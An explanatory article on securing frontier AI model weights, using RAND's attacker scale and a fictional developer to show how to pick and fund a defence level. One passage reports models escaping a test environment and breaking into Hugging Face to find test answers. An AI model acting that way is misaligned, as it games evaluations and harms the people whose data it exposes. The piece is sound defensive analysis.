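# Choosing an Attacker Level for AI Model Security and Funding the Defence It Requires

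## What is a threat model for AI model weights?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and they encode what the model can do. Companies that train frontier models, the most capable of their day, usually keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could run the model elsewhere, without the company's knowledge and without following its rules.

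A threat model for weights is a statement of what a developer is protecting, from whom, and against which routes of attack. The choice of attacker affects the cost of defence most, because possible thieves range from lone amateurs to the intelligence services of the richest states, and a defence that stops an amateur may not even slow a state down. A developer can easily find that its model needs a defence it has not paid for, and it must then decide what it can truthfully tell customers, regulators and its own board.

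### What a thief gains

An AI company has other secrets to protect, including its code, training data and network designs. The usual vocabulary for weight security comes from a study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. RAND singled out the weights because they are very expensive to make and very cheap to use. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated several thousand GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work) and reportedly cost $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. These figures don't include the training data or the years of improvements to the algorithms.

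A thief skips all of that. According to RAND, the thief needs two things besides the weights. One is computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The other is the architecture, the structure of the network before training, which many engineers know and a thief might be able to infer from the weights. The prices date from the GPT-4 era, but developing a leading model is still far more expensive than running a stolen one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the development cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

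A thief who copies the weights also escapes most of the safeguards. Some run on the company's servers, such as input and output filters, monitoring, and bans on abusive accounts, and these don't come with the copy. Others are trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a weapon. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, many safeguards are of this second kind and are built into the weights or closely coupled layers. These are copied too, but anyone who has the copy can train them away.

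The best evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In a joint paper covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. People routinely remove them. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safety filters removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of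 models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

A thief who has the weights can remove most of the safeguards, but not all of them. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it, and a thief cannot restore that knowledge just by removing the model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering was ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. They also cite research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled safeguards, and they regard the real-world strength of tamper-resistance as unsettled, so a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

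Stealing a model's weights has similar effects to publishing them, but theft is worse in some ways. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones. A developer planning to publish a model can first test it and decide to hold it back, or remove dangerous knowledge, but theft takes away that chance. Bengio and colleagues also note that thieves face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push companies to be careful.

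The victim also cannot take stolen weights back, whereas it can cut off access to a model running on a service it controls. After a tip in April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confirmed that a few contractors at outside vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used its models for purposes outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, which the contractors could reach for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. It could not have cut off the contractors' access if they had taken the weights.

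### Size and availability

RAND bases its analysis on the assumptions that frontier model files are very large, reaching terabytes, and that the models have to be online almost all the time.

The size of model weights makes them easier to protect. An engineer can memorise a network's design and explain it to someone else, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers. A thief has to move the files, and the defender can watch for and limit transfers that large. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich call weights "uniquely defensible assets" for this reason in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an IAPS think-tank study that drew on 21 experts. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression can shrink what a thief has to move, so a developer should not count size as a control in its own right.

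The need to serve users makes the weights harder to protect. A secret file is safest on a machine with no connection to any other, and a developer could keep a spare copy of the weights on one. But a commercial product also needs copies on machines that answer requests from strangers all day, typically through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send text to the model and get text back. Those machines can't be fully isolated.

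RAND points out that machines need the weights to compute an answer, but hardly any use of the model requires a person or program to read out the whole file. This makes the weights somewhat easier to protect, because a developer can put them behind an interface that returns answers but does not allow copying. How well this works depends on the attacker. *AI Security Priorities* ranks protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

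### Why "secure" needs an attacker

A doctor's surgery keeps its patient records in a locked steel cabinet. The lock will stop a curious visitor and probably delay a burglar with a crowbar for a few minutes. It won't stop the receptionist, who has a key, or a caller who persuades the receptionist to read a file aloud over the phone. Whether the cabinet is secure depends on whom the surgery wants to keep out. A threat model lists the asset (here, the records), the people the surgery worries about and the ways each of them could reach it. With that list, the surgery can see that a thicker lock would waste money if the real worry is the phone call.

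A threat model for weights works the same way, but the stakes are higher and the attackers are better equipped. It should define the asset as carefully as the attacker. RAND covers theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, but not sabotage of a model or misuse of legitimate access to it. By that definition, the contractors at Anthropic's vendors committed a serious breach but did not attack the weights.

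Anthropic named several possible attackers when it registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions nation-states, state-sponsored groups, insiders with access, people who might seek a job under a false identity, and employees whom outsiders might pressure. This is a good list of possible attackers, but it does not cover which of them the company could stop.

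Companies leave the same gap when they speak of security in general terms. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had put off the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, in part to "improve the security guarding its model weights". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he said no specific incident had prompted the decision. In its October filing, Anthropic had already cited the theft of weights as a reason for delaying pre-training and warned investors that such pauses could hold back revenue, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Because the company delayed its most important project, there is decent evidence that its leaders wanted better protection than they had. But the quoted phrase doesn't identify the attackers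 they wanted protection against, and it could describe either better checks on staff laptops or a rebuilt data centre.

RAND proposes a shared scale that sorts attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. (OC is also commonly expanded as "operational capability".) A developer can then say its defences are "likely to stop OC3 operations" instead of calling them "secure", and an outsider can ask for the evidence.

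### Four levels that can come apart

Even a sentence with a number in it can mislead, because a developer may have any of four different levels in mind.

- The warranted level is the attacker level that the consequences of theft and the likely interest of attackers call for.
- The stated level is the one the developer says it defends against, or aims to defend against.
- The funded level is the highest for which the developer has the needed controls, staff and authority in place, or has paid for them and has a delivery date.
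- The achieved level is the highest that the present defences can stop, going by testing and other evidence.

Suppose a company has trained a model that would be useful to a foreign weapons programme. Its analysts conclude that theft of the model would be harmful enough, and attractive enough to attackers, to warrant a defence against OC4. The company announces that it "aims to protect its weights from state-sponsored attackers", which most readers will take to mean OC4. The budget covers a defence against OC3, with the last controls due in eighteen months. A hired team of testers has just bypassed the controls that were supposed to stop OC3, and the evidence supports a claim of defence against OC2 only. The announcement is true, because the company does have that aim, but a customer who takes it to describe the present defence will overestimate that defence by two levels.

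Each gap between these levels calls for a different fix. If the stated level is higher than the funded one, the company has promised security it hasn't budgeted for, and it can either increase funding or lower the stated level. If the funded level is higher than the achieved one, the controls may still be on order, or they may have been delivered and failed, so more money may not help. If the warranted level is higher than all the others, the company has identified a risk that it has not covered.

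An honest threat model shows these differences, even when security is weak. The invented company would meet this standard by reporting that OC4 was warranted and OC2 achieved, although the report would not make its weights any safer. RAND accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share, but argues that outsiders need to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security, because a failure could harm far more people than the company's shareholders. Publishing a shortfall could help thieves choose a target, but a level reveals much less than a list of unpatched machines. If even the level is too sensitive to publish, a board or a regulator can still see it.

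### The public record

A developer short of test results might cite the absence of thefts as a simpler proof of its achieved level. The record appears good at first, since Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case seems to have surfaced between then and early December 2026.

RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The two counts are compatible if one separates leaks from thefts, as Bengio and colleagues do, though the developer loses control of the weights either way.

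There have been many breaches of other kinds. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, which gives no sign that the models were after weights. In October, friendly hackers got into Anthropic's internal Slack workspace through flaws in third-party software, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #192*. There are also accusations that fall short of a documented case. Anthropic's position on open-weight models quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that "authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI", but the quotation does not identify a model or a theft of weights.

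The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no model has been stolen, because a theft by a skilled attacker is unlikely to become public. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so no missing file reveals the theft. A leak onto the open internet is hard to overlook, but a state that wanted the model for its own use would have good reason to keep quiet. IAPS points out that state-sponsored Chinese groups have entered critical American networks and stayed undetected for months or even years. A victim who notices a theft may also choose not to disclose it. When IAPS wrote, most AI companies had no duty to report incidents, and OpenAI had chosen not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government.

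By Bayes' rule, a lack of reported thefts multiplies the odds that a theft has happened by the chance that such a theft would stay hidden (ignoring false reports). An invented example starts with a 20 per cent chance, or odds of one to four, of theft by amateurs and the same chance of theft by a top intelligence service. If nine in ten thefts by amateurs came to light, a clean record would cut the estimate for amateurs to about 2 per cent. If one in five thefts by the intelligence service came to light, the same record would cut the estimate for the service only to about 17 per cent. The lack of reported thefts is therefore some evidence against theft by clumsy attackers and by those who would publish or boast, but very little evidence against theft by the attackers at the top of RAND's scale.

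It also covers years when there was less to steal. Brown and colleagues expect the incentive to steal weights to grow as frontier models become more powerful and more expensive to develop.

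## How does RAND's scale rank attackers, and how has AI changed the ranking?

RAND's scale ranks how capable attackers are by the resources behind their attacks: people, time, money, and any infrastructure and access they had before they began. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting the know-how behind AI models, reprints the 2024 definitions unchanged. The table gives shortened versions.

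| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | The attacker's own | None beforehand |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, already built | None for outsiders; significant for insiders |
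| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies and physical operatives | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public expertise | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | As for OC4, plus access developed over decades |

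OC1 includes many hobbyist hackers, and OC2 includes many professionals who work alone. OC3 covers famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies work at OC4. OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states care about most.

RAND offers each level's title as an intuitive example, but the level's definition takes priority. A gang with sixty skilled members and $5 million to spend on one target is a cybercrime syndicate, but it is well above the OC3 limit, so a developer should plan for it as an OC4 operation even though no state backs it.

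The scale ranks operations, and the same attacker can run operations of very different sizes. When a capable hacking group briefly tries a low-priority target, that is an OC2 operation. When an experienced hacker sends the same crude attack to thousands of companies, it is OC1. The most capable states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but save OC5 for a few targets. So a company that says it can keep out "foreign governments" hasn't specified a level, because the level depends on how hard the government tries.

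Each category includes the capacities of those below it. A defence that an amateur can defeat with a phone call does not protect against OC4, because a state can make the same call. The budget ceiling rises unevenly, tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, and there is a lot of room between them, especially below OC5.

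### Why insiders share a category with crime groups

OC3 doesn't fit the pattern of the other levels. A senior researcher who decides to steal a model may have no budget, accomplices or hacking skill, which would put the attempt near OC1 in every column of the table except the last, but the researcher starts inside the building with a working login.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a robust defence against insiders takes about as much investment as one against crime groups, although the measures only partly overlap. OC3 therefore groups attackers by the cost of stopping them rather than by their resources, as the other categories do. This is sensible for budgeting but makes OC3 easy to misreport. A company that can keep out every criminal gang but would lose its weights to one dishonest engineer does not yet have a defence against OC3.

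RAND scored each category of attacker on a given attack by how well the member most capable of that attack could carry it out. The OC3 scores therefore describe a composite attacker with the skills of a gang and the access of an employee. Few real attackers have both, though a gang could plausibly gain that access by bribing or threatening someone on the staff.

### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 study. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. Six worked on information security for governments' national security bodies, and six were prominent in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations and two insider-threat specialists. The group was well informed, but nearly half its members worked for the companies whose defences the study was meant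 to inform.

With their help and a review of published sources, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, such as stealing a password or bribing an employee. Four of the nine categories cover ordinary digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, unusual ways of reaching data or networks, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means recruiting or pressuring people.

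RAND included most of the vectors on its list because it found evidence that someone had used them in the real world. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. If a vector is meant to defeat a particular defence, the experts assumed that the target had that defence. An operation counts as a success if it makes progress towards the weights, even if the attackers would need several more techniques to steal them. Attacks that a group could carry out but would consider too costly or risky got lower scores.

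RAND's published scores are less certain than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the estimates they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion, and it overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. It then held in-person workshops where the experts debated the scores. This procedure is reasonable for a field with so little public data, but the difference between a 3 and a 4 shouldn't have much influence on anyone's budget.

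A score of 1 is more informative because it means the experts thought an attack likely infeasible. Eight of the 38 vectors got a 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but a higher score for OC4 or OC5, so these are attacks that a state might manage but a crime group probably couldn't. Most or all of the other thirty are at least conceivable for an attacker no stronger than a crime group or an insider, so a developer that defends against OC3 already has to deal with most of the list.

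The experts agreed far less about OC4 and OC5 than about the three lower categories. They largely agreed about ordinary digital intrusion but disagreed widely about physical attacks, suppliers, spying and unusual access to networks. Most agreed that nobody knew the answer for attacks specific to AI systems.

Experts disagree about the top of the scale partly because of secrecy. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so experts who have seen classified cases are working from different evidence than those who have read only published ones. RAND concludes that its assessments may well underestimate the threat, since a list of detected attacks leaves out the undetected ones. The scores for the top two categories are the least certain in the study, and they are more likely to be too low than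 too high.

The 2026 report gives a partial check on this pattern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the same five categories to a new panel of 20 experts, with a list of 44 vectors, most of them from the earlier study. The experts again agreed on the basics and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed, along career lines, about advanced physical protections. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the cost, while most from intelligence thought them essential against states. The two studies share authors and a framework, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. But it does suggest that the disagreement about states comes from what experts have seen at work, so another round of interviews may not settle it.

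The new panel also rated several attacks, including those that use exposed passwords, badly configured systems or departing employees, as feasible for every category, including OC1. These attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, so an amateur can exploit such mistakes as easily as a state can.

### One operation and many

A feasibility score describes a single operation, but a developer has to stop every operation against it. Suppose that each operation has a 5 per cent chance of stealing a company's weights (an invented figure, since the 1-to-5 scores don't translate into percentages). If ten independent operations take place, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent.

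The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of success per attempt. To keep the total risk from ten attempts to 5 per cent, the company would need to cut the chance per attempt to about half of one per cent.

The 40 per cent figure relies on the strong assumption that the ten attempts are independent. If the 5 per cent means that one company in twenty has a security hole every attacker can find, ten attempts are hardly more dangerous than one, because they all succeed or all fail. But attackers also learn from failure, so a group's tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than its first. The figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular company, though it is a useful warning that repeated attempts can add up to a much larger risk.

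A company's claim to meet a security level is more informative if it comes with an estimate of how many attacks the company expects. RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can "likely" stop OC3 operations, but puts no percentage on the word. If a company takes it to mean 90 per cent per operation, ten independent OC3 operations in a year have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one theft. The company's claim to meet SL3 could therefore be accurate even if its weights were stolen that year.

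### What a state already owns

The OC4 budget looks oddly small. It gives one hundred people $10 million for a year, or $100,000 per person-year, which would barely pay the salaries of skilled specialists in a rich country. An OC3 gang of ten has $1 million for an operation lasting "several months". If that means six, the gang has $200,000 per person-year, twice as much as the OC4 intelligence agency.

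The agency is still far more dangerous, and having more people and more time explains only part of the difference. The rest comes from advantages that the table doesn't measure in dollars. An intelligence agency starts with tools, networks and sources that earlier budgets paid for, and with legal cover that a gang can't buy. RAND makes the same point about the cost of an attack. An analyst might estimate that one kind of flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, so twenty of them would use up the whole OC4 budget. But a state that already holds the tool can reuse it many times at a much lower cost. A defender who assumes that an attack is too expensive for anyone to attempt may be overlooking attackers who already have the tools.

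A rough check also supports the definition. One hundred OC4 operations a year, each of the maximum size, would take 10,000 people and $1 billion. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a Pentagon budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. It also cites testimony in which the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. These figures are old and come from different sources, and nobody has published how large the 231 operations were, but a top state could evidently run a hundred operations of this size a year.

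North Korea allegedly spent between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations, according to a 2015 estimate. That annual budget would have paid for dozens of OC4 operations, but a single OC5 operation at the level's spending ceiling would have taken more than a year's budget. The term "state actor" therefore covers at least two levels, OC4 and OC5, and the gap between them is the widest on the scale.

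### What a single scale hides

RAND acknowledges that its scale combines several qualities into one number. The scale works because money, skill, patience and access usually rise together, but they don't always. A company engaged in industrial espionage might have a large budget but be reluctant to take physical risks. A small group of brilliant hackers might have OC4 skills on an OC2 budget. In such cases RAND advises readers to pick the category that fits best and adjust the defence where the attacker differs from it.

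Attackers can also buy what they lack. Some criminals specialise in stealing access and selling it to others, who carry out the rest of the attack. Each participant may rank fairly low on the scale even though the group is more capable than any of its members. A developer that rates attackers one by one would miss the group's combined capability.

The scale also doesn't account for a company's location, so two companies with identical defences could have very different chances of keeping out the same OC4 agency. Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights without anyone noticing. A company would be much harder to defend in a country whose own intelligence services operate against domestic targets, because the attacker could openly use the powers of the state.

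The scale ranks operations by what they could do and does not measure whether anyone would put that much effort into attacking a particular model.

### When three people can do the work of ten

RAND's experts rated how feasible attacks were at the time, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some might change substantially. AI is a good reason to expect such a change, because RAND's definitions compare an operation to a number of people working for a period of time, and AI tools can do some of the work that once needed people.

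If three experienced hackers use AI tools that do the work of seven more, their operation is comparable to one by ten professionals, which matches the workforce in the definition of OC3. An analyst who counted only the hackers would underestimate the operation, placing it closer to OC2.

But the definition leaves unclear whether its ten professionals have AI tools, an ambiguity nobody had much reason to notice in 2024. If they don't, the category still describes the same capacity as before, the old scores still apply, and AI increases the number of attackers who reach each level. If they do, the three hackers stay at their old level, and the scores for every category need to go up. Either reading works if the developer applies it consistently. It would be a mistake to classify attackers by headcount, as though everyone had AI, and then use the scores from before they had it.

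AI can supply labour, speed and some expertise, but not decades of accumulated access, legal protection or the power to intercept a country's communications. This suggests that AI should narrow the gaps between OC1, OC2 and OC3 more than the gap between OC3 and OC4, where those state advantages matter so much. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed.

### How much AI helps attackers

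The tools have improved since 2024. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Cybench, a test of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. In May 2024, when RAND published its scores, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of them. By October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half.

Murray and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Anthropic and an academic study of malicious emails as examples of AI giving attackers meaningful help. They also infer from recent reports that determined attackers can get past the safeguards on most models. Cases like these establish that attackers use AI, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it increases their capacity, because nobody can observe the same campaign without the AI.

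To estimate the size of the effect, Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of cyberattack, ranging from OC1 to OC5. Each model calculates the expected yearly loss by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The team first estimated these quantities for attackers with no useful help from AI, then for attackers with unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025, and finally for attackers with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

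Human experts made the estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, in which an OC3 gang extorts money from small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for anything implausible.

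The extortion scenario has the most detailed published numbers. Those below come from the simulated experts, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| Estimate for OC3 extortion of small companies | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
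| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Total yearly loss | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two columns, but both ranges are very wide and mostly overlap. The upper end of the October 2025 estimate is about 200 times the lower end.

The baseline without AI is 10 gangs making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4 per cent chance of success and a loss of about $102 million a year. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, so the table does not show that AI made attacks less likely to succeed or left the losses unchanged. The team calculated the baseline by multiplying its best guesses and left out the final step, in which the victim pays, while the table gives the peaks of lopsided simulated distributions. Multiplying the simulated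 experts' most likely value for each step, again without the payment, gives a chance of success of about 11 per cent with the AI of October 2025 and about 14 per cent with the stronger AI. This arithmetic is rough, but it is closer to a fair comparison with the baseline and suggests a moderate increase.

The human experts expected larger increases in total losses than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger for the same scenario. The two groups gave similar answers about the chance of success at each step but differed on quantities such as the number of attackers. The human estimates were not fully reliable either. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

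The AI of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues had deliberately chosen scenarios in which they expected AI to help. The largest increase was in the OC1 scenario, where amateurs use deceptive emails to redirect payments, which fits the idea that AI helps weak attackers most. However, they found no clear relationship between an attacker's level and the benefit from AI.

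Two OC4 scenarios, in which a state-level attacker tries to disrupt an electricity network, are closer to an AI company's position because the targets are better defended. The team judged the larger network's defences to be roughly on the border between SL3 and SL4. The simulated experts consistently said that the AI of October 2025 could not yet meaningfully help with sophisticated attacks on the larger network, but that an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could. With that stronger AI in the model, more attackers targeted large networks relative to small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less for large networks than for small ones.

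The study's comparison of large and small targets is its closest test of whether AI lifts an attacker to the next level. AI increased OC3 gangs' attacks on small companies, but the number of gangs attacking large ones rose little. This is some evidence that AI makes OC3 gangs more active, but little evidence that it raises them to OC4.

At OC5, AI even reduced the expected harm from espionage in the model. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled operators or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowers the average when the baseline has a long tail of bad outcomes. The team points to this second effect, so the result may be partly an artefact of the method and should not reassure developers.

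Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Some of their simplifications probably exaggerate the risk, because they assume attackers get past every safeguard and leave out defenders who use AI to improve their protection. Others probably understate it, since one of the two benchmarks had no results for the newest models. None of the scenarios involves stealing model weights. The best AI has also improved since October 2025, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models suggests.

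The more durable finding is that AI helped with both the quantity and the quality of attacks, and that no single factor explained most of the increase. The repeated-attempts formula shows why this combination is worrying. Ten attempts with a 5 per cent chance each give a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. Doubling the number of attempts raises this to 64 per cent, and doubling the chance per attempt raises it to 65 per cent. Doubling both raises it to 88 per cent, without any attacker becoming dramatically more skilled.

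A developer using the scale today should therefore rate the attacks again instead of copying the 2024 scores. The eight vectors that the experts placed beyond OC3's reach are a good place to start, because a one-point increase there can change which defences SL3 requires. As a starting rule, RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop. If AI has raised OC3's score on one of those eight from 1 to 2, a measure that RAND reserved for SL4 or SL5 now belongs in SL3, and a company following the 2024 list would be missing it.

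## Which attacker should a given model be protected against?

RAND's scale lets a developer name an attacker, but it doesn't settle which attacker to name. RAND states that its levels do not by themselves imply what security a company should aim for, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that choice to whoever holds the asset. A developer can find the warranted level for each of its models in six steps:

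1. List the assets and every copy of each.
2. Estimate the harm if someone steals each one.
3. Ask who would want it, and how much effort they would put into getting it.
4. Find the lowest level of defence that leaves no unacceptable theft uncovered.
5. Check that level's description against the real adversaries.
6. Set a review date.

Several of these steps adapt a method from the nuclear industry, which the IAEA's *National nuclear security threat assessment, design basis threats and representative threat statements* (2021) sets out for governments. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

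Pennard, a fictional developer used here as an example, has 1,000 staff, 40 of them in security, and three models. It has published the weights of the oldest. Customers pay to use the second, its production model, through an API. The third is an unreleased research model that Pennard's engineers use to design and run AI experiments.

### Assets and copies

A developer usually has more copies of a model than it first thinks. RAND considers five settings in which a copy may need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public API, and the premises of a customer who runs the model independently. It also lists less secure copies among the attack vectors, because a thief who finds one can ignore the defences around the others. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops.

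The warranted level is therefore set for each model and applies to every copy of it. Pennard finds its production model on the machines that serve customers, in a backup, on a server where one team adapts it for new tasks, and at a hospital group that runs it on site. The research model is on the training cluster, and there are also snapshots saved during training and a compressed version that a test team made for convenience. The late snapshots and the compressed version can do almost everything the final model can, so Pennard counts them as copies too.

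The published model doesn't need protection from theft because, as RAND points out, there is no value in securing particular copies of weights that anyone can download. Pennard still has a reason to guard the official download page, since an intruder could swap the file for a tampered one. The exemption covers only the exact weights that Pennard published. If it later trains a private version on confidential data, that version is a new asset.

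### How much harm a theft would do

Pennard should assess each model without the safeguards that a thief could remove by retraining it. Pennard can learn very little about the harm a stolen copy could do from a test in which the production model refuses to help with a crime. If nobody has tested a model yet, the cautious choice is to assume the worst. RAND calls the assessment of large-scale risks from models a nascent field and mentions the option of protecting potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. Many companies already set capability thresholds in their frontier safety policies, and these can provide a first estimate.

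Some abilities raise the warranted level of protection more than others, for different reasons. A model that can help people make weapons that cause mass casualties is most useful to those who couldn't otherwise make them, many of whom are far less capable than a leading state. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, so a model with this ability warrants protection against at least OC3, even if no government wants it. Even theft by a state that already has such weapons is a risk, because its copy could leak or be passed on.

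A model's military value matters because it affects who would want to attack it. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software would be useful to any intelligence agency, and agencies can mount OC4 operations.

A model that automates AI research would help a thief build better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stolen weights, which a thief can use at once, with stolen know-how, which gives a "generative advantage" because the thief can apply it to successive generations of models. A model that can do AI research offers both advantages, since the thief can run it immediately and use it to produce new know-how.

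The level is lower if a comparable open model exists, because a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the free one. A short useful life also lowers it. To judge how long a technique will stay valuable, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask whether the field will overtake it and how soon someone else will discover it independently. The advantage can last from weeks to years. The same questions apply to weights. For example, RAND's definition of OC4 describes an operation lasting a year. If open models will match a product eight months after launch, an agency that starts such an operation on launch day will finish it when an equivalent model is already free to download.

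This argument has limits. An agency may have been inside the company's network for years before the model existed. A model that can, for example, guide someone through making a pathogen also stays just as dangerous after newer models have overtaken it commercially. Its theft becomes less harmful only when the same help is freely available elsewhere.

Pennard tests copies of its models with the safeguards removed. The production model would help criminals with fraud and with attacks on badly maintained systems, but it adds little to what open models already offer. The research model runs experiments that would take Pennard's engineers days, and it has found several software flaws that nobody had reported. Pennard's analysts think it could save a state laboratory about a year of work.

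### Who would want it

The IAEA describes an adversary by motivation, intention and capability, but is wary of relying on the first two. It advises against excluding a highly capable adversary for seeming to lack a motive, unless the evidence about motive is good enough. This advice suits AI companies because they know very little about what foreign agencies plan to do.

Motive still matters, because a state decides how large an operation to mount against each target. A top state runs many OC4 operations, so a model doesn't have to be especially important to attract one. To attract an OC5 operation, it would have to compete for priority with an enemy's military secrets.

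The people who would steal a model also include some who couldn't run it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an attacker without the computing power or engineers to exploit stolen know-how could sell it to someone who has both. A thief could sell model weights in the same way, and a gang could also threaten to publish them unless the company pays.

### Finding the level

For each category on the scale, Pennard asks how likely an operation of that size is before the next review and how much harm its success would do. Pennard needs to cover every category for which the combination of likelihood and harm is unacceptable, so the warranted level is the highest of these. It would be a mistake to stop at the lowest category whose success would be unacceptable. If nobody should have a certain model, even theft by an amateur is unacceptable, so a developer following that rule would prepare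 only for OC1.

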